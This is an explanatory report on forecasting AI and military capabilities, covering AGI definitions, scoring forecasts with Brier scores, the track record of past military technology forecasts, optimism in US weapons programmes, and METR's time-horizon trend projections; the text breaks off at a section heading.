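# Forecasting progress in military and general AI capabilities: how current methods work, where they fail and what better ones would need

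## What does a forecast of AI capability predict?

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, when people will use them, and what will change as a result. Academic survey teams, AI companies, policy institutes and public forecasting websites produce these forecasts. Governments want them because they commit money to weapons, defences and regulation long before the results arrive, and the leading AI systems change many times in the meantime.

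The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reviews the country's costliest weapon programmes every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the average major programme now takes over 12 years to deliver a capability, and GAO specifies elsewhere that this means only an initial capability. GAO expects the average to rise because several programmes have delayed interim milestones without changing their delivery dates.

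Leading AI models follow one another much faster. The research institute Epoch AI combines scores on more than 50 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one index of language-model capability and records which model ranks first. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days from March 2023. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, did so for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch counts even leads within the margin of error, so under a stricter count several models would have led for longer. By comparison, a weapon programme that began on the day GPT-4 appeared would, at the average pace, deliver its first equipment in 2035.

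Software can be deployed sooner than that. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, told its AI office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. That is a goal, and it doesn't speed up the delivery of airframes, missiles or trained crews. Anyone who specifies an aircraft today still has to guess what software it will carry in the late 2030s. The US Air Force has left part of that decision open for its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. It ordered the airframes from General Atomics and Anduril. DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026) reports that it set up a separate contest between Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace for the main autonomy software.

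### Existence, use and effect

General AI capability means what an AI system can do across many kinds of task, as shown in tests or in use. Military capability means the ability of armed forces to achieve an effect against an opponent, and it requires equipment, people, training and supply as well as software. A model that plans air strikes well in a test has already shown general AI capability, but it adds to military capability only once an air force has connected it to aircraft, crews and munitions and has practised using the combined system.

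Forecasts also differ in the stage they are about. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND, separate three stages. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, which the researchers then checked and revised.) Put so as to cover military as well as civilian cases, they are:

- **A capability exists.** The first system that can do the thing is running somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. Outsiders may not know, and laboratory tests may not settle the matter even for the developer.
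- **Armed forces field it, or people widely use it.** Fielding means that operational units have the system in useful numbers.
- **It has a measurable effect**, for instance on productivity, employment or the balance of power between states.

Suppose an AI researcher predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level across most cognitive work) by 2030, and an economist predicts no major effect on employment until 2045. Sarma and colleagues use this example to show that both can be right, because the researcher is predicting when a capability will exist and the economist is predicting when it will have an effect. The gap can be much longer than fifteen years. In US manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power, so two forecasters of electrification could have named years up to forty apart and both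 been right. Software spreads faster than electric motors, and OpenAI's ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but the delay between use and effect could still be long.

The stages are easy to confuse in military news. In September 2026 General Atomics delivered an FQ-42, one of the two CCA types, to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. *General Atomics delivers FQ-42 Vengeance to Nevada air base* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the aircraft went there for test and evaluation, a stage before fielding. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Air Force plans an operational capability for the end of the decade. How much difference the aircraft would make against an opponent's air force is a separate question.

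Which stage matters depends on the decision. A government worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks has to watch for when the capability first appears, because it can do damage well before it is widely used. A labour ministry planning retraining schemes has more time and can wait to see the effects on jobs.

### Definitions of AGI

Many long-range forecasts take AGI as their target, and AGI has no agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues collect eight.

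| Definition | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Economic task completion | AI performs most economically valuable work at or above human level (the approach of OpenAI's charter) |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | AI carries out most human professions at least as well as a typical person |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | AI matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills |
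| Cognitive equivalence | AI matches a well-educated adult across ten domains of mental ability, such as reasoning and memory |
| Autonomous goal-pursuit | AI forms and pursues complex goals in many fields without a person specifying the methods |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI does all or nearly all of the research and development that produces better AI |
| Automated science | AI does novel research at expert level, from hypothesis to experiment |
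| Transformative AI | AI changes the economy or society at least as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did |

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, while the other seven definitions describe what a system can do. A forecast of transformative AI therefore belongs to a different stage from a forecast of HLMI, even when both are called "AGI timelines".

Even a single label can have more than one definition. The table's wording of HLMI comes from the chapter on definitions, but in their summary Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task. That is a far higher bar, because a system could do most jobs as well as the typical worker and still do worse than people at thousands of particular tasks. Such differences matter because survey answers can shift by years or decades with the wording of the question.

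Cognitive equivalence has the advantage of producing a number. The researchers who proposed it in 2025 adapted psychological test batteries to AI and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 57%, with serious deficits in long-term memory. Other writers would define the threshold by inputs, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. Regulators can observe inputs more easily than abilities, but the same input can yield quite different abilities, and developers can deliberately stay just below a threshold.

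Sarma and colleagues report that participants' policy recommendations in 2024 wargames varied dramatically with the definition of AGI they adopted and the lead time they thought they had. The eight definitions also omit much that a defence ministry cares about. A system could meet none of them and still be dangerous in cyber operations or biology. The definitions compare AI with human workers, human minds or past economies, and none mentions an opponent, so meeting one would not by itself establish any military capability.

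### From a claim to a question

A checkable forecast has four parts: an event, a date, a probability, and a resolution criterion, which is a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the event happened. Without a date and a resolution criterion, a claim such as "AI will transform air combat" cannot turn out false, because its defenders can always point to some change or ask for more time.

To rewrite the claim, start by choosing a stage. Take fielding, for which there is an official target. Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026) reports that Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, announced an intention to have at least 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032. This already contains a number and a year, and it looks almost ready to score. It isn't, for several reasons:

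- "By 2032" could mean before the year begins or before it ends.
- "Autonomous aircraft" could cover CCAs alone, or also one-way attack drones and the cheap strike aircraft that the service calls Massed Modular Aircraft. Meink's speech included an expectation of "tens of thousands in the inventory by 2030", apparently about the Massed Modular Aircraft, although he also gave a plan to field 100 of those in 2029. If types that numerous count, 500 is trivial.
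- "In service" might or might not include the FQ-42 now under test at Creech.
- Somebody has to be able to look up the answer. Defence Blog's *U.S. Air Force just greenlit two robot fighter jets* (2026) notes that the Air Force has not disclosed how many CCAs it ordered in June 2026.

A version that settles these points might read:

> Will the US Air Force have at least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft assigned to operational squadrons on 31 December 2032? Test and training aircraft, one-way attack drones and Massed Modular Aircraft do not count. The answer will come from the Air Force's published inventory for that date or, if none is published by the end of 2033, from a GAO count. If GAO gives no count either, the question is void.

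This is stricter than Meink's target, which may well include other types. Someone testing Meink's promise would write the second sentence differently and get a different probability.

The same claim yields other questions at the other stages. A question about existence is whether a CCA will shoot down a flying target drone with a live missile before the end of 2027. A looser question could already count as resolved, because the Air Force's first live-fire test, with Anduril's FQ-44, used an inert missile and a simulated target. A question about effect is whether CCAs will account for at least half of American air-to-air kills in the next war between the United States and a state that flies fighter aircraft. This comes closest to what "transform air combat" seems to mean, but it may never resolve because such a war may not happen.

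Events that are easy to check are often narrower than the ones people care about. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting platforms have to replace "AGI" with a list of verifiable achievements. They think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions, because a narrower target is easier to reach.

### Choosing a probability

A sensible starting point for a forecast is the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. GAO found that 18 of 40 programmes that entered a US rapid-acquisition pathway between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies when they entered. A forecaster asked whether the next programme will also enter with immature technologies can start at 45% and adjust for what is known about that programme.

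For the 500 aircraft the right comparison is less obvious. The Air Force awarded the first CCA contracts in 2024, and a major programme that took the average 12 years from then would reach only initial capability in 2036. By that standard, 500 aircraft in squadrons by the end of 2032 looks unlikely. A truer base rate than the average delay would be the share of past programmes that put their planned numbers into service within about eight years. But CCA has not been typical so far, since the aircraft went from contract to first flight in under 18 months. General Atomics also says it is on track to deliver six aircraft a month, which would come to 450 from one manufacturer between October 2026 and the end of 2032.

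That rate is the company's claim, and Stassis reports that the company is paying for production itself while government funding plans mature. Defence Blog reports that the Air Force's nearer goal is to buy more than 150 combat-capable CCAs by the end of the decade, which could leave most of the 500 for the last two or three years. Two careful forecasters might give probabilities of 10% and 60% for the same question, mostly because they chose different comparisons.

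AGI has no base rate at all, since nothing of the kind has happened. Forecasters can only borrow from looser analogies such as electrification.

### Scoring the answer

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. If the Air Force does have its 500 aircraft, the forecaster who gave 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and the one who gave 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it does not, they score 0.01 and 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. (Some authors add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure, so scores from different publications need checking before anyone compares them.)

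One result is weak evidence of who the better forecaster is. If one of ten such questions turns out "yes", a forecaster who gave 10% every time scores 0.81 once and 0.01 nine times, an average of 0.09. A forecaster who gave 60% every time scores 0.16 once and 0.36 nine times, an average of 0.34. The 10% forecaster did much better over the series, despite scoring worse on the one event that happened.

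The example also shows what calibration means: agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Events to which a calibrated forecaster assigns 10% happen about one time in ten. The Brier score rewards this. If events of some kind really occur with frequency *q*, a forecaster who always states *p* can expect an average score of

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse, so forecasters who want a good score do best to state what they believe.

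Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster very useful, though. If 45% of programmes continued to have immature technologies, a forecaster who said 45% for every new programme would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.2475 on average, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A more useful forecaster gives high probabilities to the programmes that do have immature technologies and low ones to the rest.

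None of this can yet be done for AGI. Sarma and colleagues consider the lack of resolved forecasts one of the field's main weaknesses. A median date of 2047 cannot be scored in 2026, and a good record on questions that close within a year or two does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event.

### Four families of method

Trend extrapolation measures how fast a quantity, such as a benchmark score, has grown and projects that growth forward. Compute models estimate how much computation (compute) a given level of AI would need and when developers will have that much, in some versions allowing for AI that speeds up AI research. Expert surveys collect dates or probabilities from AI researchers and other specialists and report the spread of answers. Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets gather probabilities from many people on questions with fixed resolution criteria and reward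 accurate forecasters. Sarma and colleagues point out that most of this work predicts when a capability will first exist, and much less of it predicts deployment or effects.

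## How accurate have forecasts of military technology been?

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but the target dates of many military technology forecasts have passed. Researchers have scored several sets of old forecasts, both military and civilian. The scores range from 14% to 89%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how the researchers scored the forecasts.

### Forecasts from the 1990s for 2020

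In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) searched publications from 1990 to 2000 for predictions about military technology in 2020. Kott was then chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, and Perconti was its director. They chose five sources: an article in *US News & World Report*, a think-tank report by Michael Vickers, the findings of an Army project called Army After Next (some of whose forecasts were for 2025), a book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, and a novel by Ralph Peters, who was an Army intelligence officer when he wrote it.

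They took 81 statements from these, leaving out anything about nuclear, chemical or biological warfare, anything purely naval or airborne, and anything too vague to judge or too secret to check. They also removed hedges, so a statement that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress in research became a statement that it would be available. The 81 statements vary in boldness, from the prediction that a combat vehicle will manoeuvre without touching the ground to the prediction that computers will be widely used on the battlefield.

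Ten senior civilian scientists from the US Army scored the statements in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), with partial credit in between. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view rather than an average, and gave extra weight to the assessors who knew the field best and to clear published evidence.

Kott and Perconti counted a statement as entirely true if, by 2020, a system in any country had reached Technology Readiness Level 8, which means that the complete system has been built and has passed its tests and demonstrations. A system also counted if it was on sale or in operational use, even experimentally. They deliberately did not ask whether armed forces had fielded the system in numbers, because forces often wait for a war before they do that. The study therefore tests whether a capability existed, even if it was little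 used or made no difference.

By this standard, the 81 statements averaged 0.76. The assessors found 66 of them (81%) at least half true. Kott and Perconti also counted 72 (89%) that pointed to an area with significant progress and active research, whether or not the predicted system existed. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) restated the result for the NATO Defense College as 76% or better, depending on the definition of accuracy. By their own counts, the figure could be slightly lower, since only 59 of the 81 statements (73%) were more than half true.

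Forecasts about information technologies were much more accurate than forecasts about technologies meant to have physical effects. Statements about sensing averaged 0.95 and those about cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, while statements about weapons fired at visible targets averaged only 0.50. When Kott and Perconti combined the categories, they got 0.87 for 38 information statements and 0.65 for 43 physical ones. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0044, or 0.035 if half-true statements count as failures).

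Visible-target weapons scored low partly because the forecasters contradicted one another. Peters and the magazine article predicted aircraft carrying lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while O'Hanlon expected no laser weapons on ground or air vehicles. Peters also predicted an electromagnetic gun on a gunship, and O'Hanlon ruled such guns out. With two such pairs among its nine statements, this category could hardly have averaged more than 0.78. But adding back the two lost points would raise the physical group's score only from 0.65 to 0.70, so most of the gap needs another explanation.

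### O'Hanlon marks his own forecasts

O'Hanlon's book supplied 33 of the 81 statements, alone or with another source. It also contained a broader set of forecasts, and he later graded these himself in O'Hanlon (2018), *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*.

In the 1990s many American analysts believed that a revolution in military affairs was about to begin. They pointed to the doubling of computing power every 18 to 24 months and argued that other military technologies were starting to improve at a similar pace. O'Hanlon checked this claim for each of 29 technologies. He started with the limits set by physics, read the research literature and then consulted experts, including some at the major weapons laboratories. The physical limits were enough to rule out some claims, such as the prediction that new sensors would make the oceans transparent. No form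 of electromagnetic radiation travels much further than 100 to 200 metres through water.

He gave each technology one of three grades for 2000–2020. "Moderate" meant an improvement of up to a couple of tens of percent, "high" meant perhaps 50 to 100 percent, and "revolutionary" meant that forces would be able to do important things on the battlefield that they could not even attempt before. In 2018 he graded all 29 again in the light of what had happened:

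| Grade forecast in 2000 | Moderate in 2018 | High in 2018 | Revolutionary in 2018 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 17 | 2 | 0 | 19 |
| High | 7 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Revolutionary | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 2 | 3 | 29 |

He kept 19 of his 29 grades, or 66%. Progress in computer hardware and software was revolutionary, as he had expected. All eight of his "high" grades were wrong. Seven of those technologies, such as chemical sensors and radio-frequency weapons, had improved only moderately, and the eighth, robotics, had advanced at a revolutionary pace.

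O'Hanlon thinks he underrated robotics because he looked at technologies separately. Small, cheap computers made drones far more useful, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the US military badly wanted aircraft that could search for people and kill them without risking a pilot. He also admits that, although he expected much better computers, he did not adequately foresee how vulnerable they would make the forces that depended on them. He now thinks this vulnerability may be the most consequential development of the period. Cyber vulnerability was not one of his 29 categories, so this failure does not appear in the table and did not lower his score.

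O'Hanlon (2018), in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, repeated the exercise with ten more categories, including AI and offensive cyber operations. He thought the next twenty years might well be more revolutionary than the last twenty, and O'Hanlon (2022) made the same forecast again. It is too early to judge that forecast. Laird (2026), in *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force*, reports that O'Hanlon now speaks of a "close fight revolution" in the wars in Ukraine and Iran but still sees limits to how far drones can replace manoeuvre warfare.

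### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

An older and more ambitious list did worse. In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which included 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes how Richard Albright had them marked in 2002. Eight experts rated each one on a five-point scale:

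1. a remarkable prediction that has come true
2. a good prediction that has come true
3. not yet
4. wrong
5. "What were they thinking?"

A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and pervasive use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and inexpensive, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence. About 80% of the computing and communications forecasts were right, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found much the same pattern for 2020. Albright suggests this is because computers and communications had already been getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so a forecaster could continue the trend. Kott and Perconti think the cause is still far from obvious.

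Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser considers other readings but concludes that Kahn and Wiener expected that share of the list to come true. If they had given every item a 90% probability and 45% of the items had happened, their average Brier score would have been 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item 50%.

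These projects graded forecasts by different rules. Albright counted a forecast as wrong if it had "not yet" come true, but the same forecast could have counted towards Kott and Perconti's 89% if researchers were still making progress on it. The 14% comes from a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti cite, and is the success rate for general technology forecasts that looked 11 years or more ahead. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A prediction made in 2000 for 2020 would have had to come true between 2014 and 2026. If the technology had arrived in 2008, the prediction would have failed that test but passed Kott and Perconti's.

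### What a hit rate leaves out

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed past forecasting exercises to find out how far it could rely on forecasts ten or more years ahead. It found little to learn from them. The review lists the studies by Kott and Perconti, Albright, and Fye and colleagues among those with many of the problems it describes.

**Vague wording** makes some forecasts hard to score. One 1964 forecast was that weather forecasts would become reliable between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't define how accurate a reliable forecast is. Kott and Perconti excluded the vaguest statements but kept some loose ones, such as "Essential battlefield data will be collected into a digital warehouse". They acknowledge that their assessors had to guess what some authors meant. The assessors also knew what armies had built since. Someone who has seen a modern military database can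 easily read the warehouse prediction as a description of it, whatever its author meant in 1997.

**Few forecasters stated probabilities**, which makes calibration impossible to check. Kott and Perconti made this problem worse by removing the hedges from forecasts, which can lower good forecasters' scores as well as raise bad ones'. If a forecaster listed ten technologies as possible, meaning a 30% chance each, and three arrived, the forecaster would be perfectly calibrated but would score only 30%.

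**The samples are selected.** Open Philanthropy complains that believers in long-range forecasting usually cite a few brilliant predictions and skeptics cite a few terrible ones. Kott and Perconti searched more systematically, but they could only use forecasts that gave specific technologies and a date, and the forecasters had chosen what to write about. They also didn't count technologies that appeared but that nobody in the sample had predicted. They suggest that this omission limits the study more than the difficulty of scoring the forecasts does. In their view, failing to predict a technology is as serious as predicting one that never arrives, and a country that fails to foresee a critical weapon may face a catastrophic surprise from an adversary that has it.

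**Nobody recorded a naive forecast** to compare the experts with. This matters because the easiest way to get a high hit rate is to predict easy things. Suppose that 55 of the 81 statements each had a 95% chance of coming true, and the other 26 each had a 50% chance. Someone with no special insight who wrote down all 81 could expect about 52 hits from the first group and 13 from the second. That total of 65, or 80%, is close to the 66 statements that Kott and Perconti counted as at least half true.

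Now suppose that someone else picks long shots from a field in which one in five comes true, and 40% of the picks succeed. That forecaster has half the hit rate but has chosen twice as well as chance. A simple skill score shows the difference:

skill = (*h* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

Here *h* is the forecaster's hit rate and *b* is the naive method's. A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who matches the naive method scores 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score. The forecaster who picked long shots scores (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.25, and the one who made the 81 easy statements scores 0.

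For the Army study, *b* is unknown. If informed people in the 1990s could have scored 0.6 without much effort, an average of 0.76 would mean a skill of 0.4. If they could have scored 0.8, it would mean a skill of −0.2. Measuring *b* would have required polling such people on the same statements at the time.

A forecast that graded all 29 technologies in O'Hanlon's table "moderate" would have been right 24 times. O'Hanlon was right 19 times, which gives him a skill of −1 against that baseline. This is a little unfair to him, because the all-moderate forecast would have missed computers and robotics, the changes that a defence ministry most needed to know about, and O'Hanlon got computers right. He was also arguing against people who expected revolutions in many fields at once. A forecast of "revolutionary" for every technology would have been right 3 times, and against that baseline his skill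 is 0.62. Because the choice of baseline can reverse the verdict, forecasters should fix it before they know the outcome.

The last problem is **weak incentives**. Most authors had no reason to expect anyone to check their forecasts, and Open Philanthropy found no sign that the people behind even the most prominent exercises ever checked them. Newer exercises may be no easier to check. *A Critical View Of NATO’s Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* criticises NATO's current twenty-year outlook for its opaque method, among other things.

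### Eight centuries of small arms

Where past measurements exist, a naive forecast is to continue the trend. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, argues that weapons have trends steady enough for this. He compared mobile weapons that fire directly at a target, from medieval archers to modern tanks, mainly by the kinetic energy they could deliver per unit of time, divided by their own mass. On average, this figure doubled about every 60 years before the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. If the later rate holds, it will roughly quadruple in thirty years, although individual weapons fall above and below the trend.

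Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, looked for a similar law for the infantryman's personal weapon since about 1200. No single property shows one. By their figures, the ball from an eighteenth-century Brown Bess musket carried about twice the energy of a bullet from an M27 assault rifle of 2008. The rifle wins on other things, with 700 shots a minute instead of 3. So they multiplied four properties together, each raised to a power:

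*f* = *k* · *v*ᵃ · *r*ᵇ · *m*ᶜ · *s*ᵈ

where *v* is muzzle velocity, *r* effective range, *m* the mass of the projectile and *s* the rate of fire. They fitted the powers to more than 120 weapons at the same time as the curve that *f* follows over the years, and they tried five shapes of curve. They report a trend that speeds up over time, faster than a plain exponential.

Kott and colleagues built *f* to grow smoothly, so a good fit to the weapons used to build it is weak evidence about weapons that don't exist yet. A more demanding test would be a backtest that fits the formula to weapons from before 1900, say, and checks how well it predicts later ones. They call *f* a "figure of regularity" and leave open whether it measures performance. It doesn't measure the chance of winning a battle, which also depends on the other side's weapons.

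### Optimism inside weapons programmes

Herbert Lin, a physicist at Stanford University, describes a much worse record. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) collects examples of American programmes that delivered far less than their supporters promised.

| Programme | What supporters said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nike-X missile defence | The Secretary of the Army said in 1966 that engineers had solved all the major problems | One site of a successor system opened in 1975 and closed within months |
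| Strategic Defense Initiative | Its director said the country could do almost anything technically if it decided to | Tens of billions of dollars produced no deployed defensive weapon |
| Airborne Laser | An Air Force secretary thought it might rank with the atomic bomb and the jet engine | The Pentagon mothballed it in 2011 |
| Future Combat Systems, a network of new Army vehicles, drones and sensors | Managers felt they had to stay positive to keep people motivated | The Army spent at least $19 billion before the programme's cancellation |
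| Navy rail gun, which fires projectiles electromagnetically | Officials and contractors called it revolutionary | The Navy gave up in 2021 after 15 years and about $500 million |

One cause Lin offers is the planning fallacy, which means estimating time and cost from a best case while ignoring how similar projects went. Another is the US military's "can-do" culture, in which doubts about engineering or money can look like defeatism. The armed services also compete for budgets, and a manager who is frank about a programme's problems may lose it to a rival. Lin uses the established term "strategic misrepresentation" for forecasts that people deliberately distort to win approval or funding. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a manager's optimistic forecast is sincere or a deliberate distortion.

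Lin chose his cases to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how often programmes disappoint. Open Philanthropy found the same weakness in arguments from anecdote. Lin does mention successes, including precision weapons and stealth.

His findings and Kott and Perconti's are mostly compatible because they concern different things. Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology existed anywhere by a certain year. His findings concern programmes, which have to deliver a particular weapon to a particular service on time and at an affordable price, and the weapon then has to be worth having. The Navy's rail gun fired projectiles at hypersonic speed in tests, so a forecast that such a gun would fire would have been right. But the barrels wore out quickly, the gun fired slowly, ships had too little electrical power for it, and warships never carried it.

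It also matters who is forecasting. In 2000 O'Hanlon expected only moderate progress in lasers and electric guns, and in 2018 he saw no reason to change either rating. The Navy funded the rail gun for most of those years. O'Hanlon was an outsider with no programme to protect, and he had looked at the physics before making his forecast. Kott says people should have been able to predict in the 1990s that the technology for Future Combat Systems was decades away, and he and Lin agree about that programme. A high accuracy rate for independent forecasts makes the optimism of the programme's managers harder to excuse.

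It is harder to forecast what effects a military technology will have than whether it will exist, and forecasters have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic about those effects. In the early 1970s the United States put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target, and American officials expected the lead to last a generation. The Soviet Union soon did the same with bigger missiles that could carry more warheads. Expectations for satellite navigation were too low. In 1977 government auditors objected that nobody had formally established a need for GPS, and early in the 1991 Gulf War a portable receiver still weighed eight kilograms. Today the US military worries that it depends on GPS too much. Lin connects such cases with Amara's law, the observation that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

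Planners also need evidence about the effects of a technology, and there is less of it. In *Betting on blue*, another paper for the NATO Defense College, Connable (2026) calls the evidence behind acquisition forecasts inadequate, at least for land warfare. The high scores for information technology do not fill that gap. One of the 81 statements predicted that a system would use automated target recognition, and under Kott and Perconti's rules an experimental system in operational use would be enough to make it true, even if it performed poorly. Lin describes a test of an experimental American algorithm of this kind, trained to find missiles using images of a single missile seen at an angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, and it reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers.

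## How far ahead do capability trend lines reach?

Old forecasts came true most often in computing, where a steady trend already existed. Forecasters who extrapolate AI trends rely on those trends being similarly steady. How far ahead a trend line is useful depends on its shape and on whether the tests can still measure the newest systems, and researchers were arguing about both in 2026.

A long trend line needs a scale without a ceiling, and ordinary benchmark scores stop at 100%. If the best systems score 40%, 60% and 80% in successive years, a straight line reaches 100% in the fourth year, even if the systems keep improving for another decade. Two scales without this limit are widely used. One, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is the length of the tasks a model can complete. The other is Epoch AI's benchmark index.

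### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that a model completes 50% of the time.

To measure how long a task takes people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete it as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or a researcher's estimate if there are none. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR adopted in January 2026, has 228 tasks that take people from a second to more than 20 hours.

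METR then gives the same tasks to an AI model, several times each, and records every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the next step. METR assumes that the probability of success, *p*, falls with the task's length, *t*, along an S-shaped logistic curve:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

It uses the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the model's passes and fails. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is 0.5, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's figures for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 imply a horizon of roughly 12 hours and a *β* of roughly 0.6. With those values, the curve predicts success on 70% of attempts at three-hour tasks and 30% of attempts at 48-hour tasks.

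Finally, METR plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here *h*₀ is the horizon at the start, *t* is now the time since then, and *d* is the doubling time.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with that horizon may also have better or worse than even odds on a particular 12-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR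 times are new to each task, so a "two-hour task" is what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

### From a horizon to a date

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, takes log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings, so the date depends on the doubling time. The last column extends the same line to October 2028.

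| Doubling time | Basis | Time to a 167-hour horizon | Horizon in October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 11 months (January 2027) | about 23,000 hours |
| 122 days | A round four months | 15 months (May 2027) | about 3,000 hours |
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | 24 months (February 2028) | about 370 hours |

The 89- and 196-day rates come from Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) released in January 2026. The older four-month rate comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which describes it as a possible acceleration during 2024.

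A year after Opus 4.6, the fastest and slowest trend lines differ by a factor of nearly five. By October 2028 they differ by a factor of more than 60, with the slowest projecting a horizon of a little over two months of human work and the fastest nearly twelve years. An error in the starting point matters much less. If the true horizon in February 2026 was six hours, each line would reach a given horizon one doubling time later, which is three months at the fastest rate and six and a half at the slowest.

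The 89- and 196-day figures also predate a correction on 3 March 2026, when METR removed a term from its calculation that had penalised steep curves and so made every fit slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, so corrected doubling times should be somewhat longer. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

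The slope of the trend line also depends on the choice of tasks. For models released since 2024, METR's old task suite gave a doubling time of 109 days and the new one gave 89. The new tasks lowered METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which steepened the line.

Other choices matter less. METR treats its estimate of how long each task takes a human as exact, although the estimate often comes from a few people or a guess. When the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty throughout the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. The check did not test whether METR's stronger testers tended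 to get the harder tasks, a bias that could also change the doubling time.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's horizon estimates rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If Fithian is right, the 89-day rate partly reflects fast progress through a range where tasks hardly get harder, and forecasters should be wary of extending it to tasks that take weeks.

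### Many benchmarks on one scale

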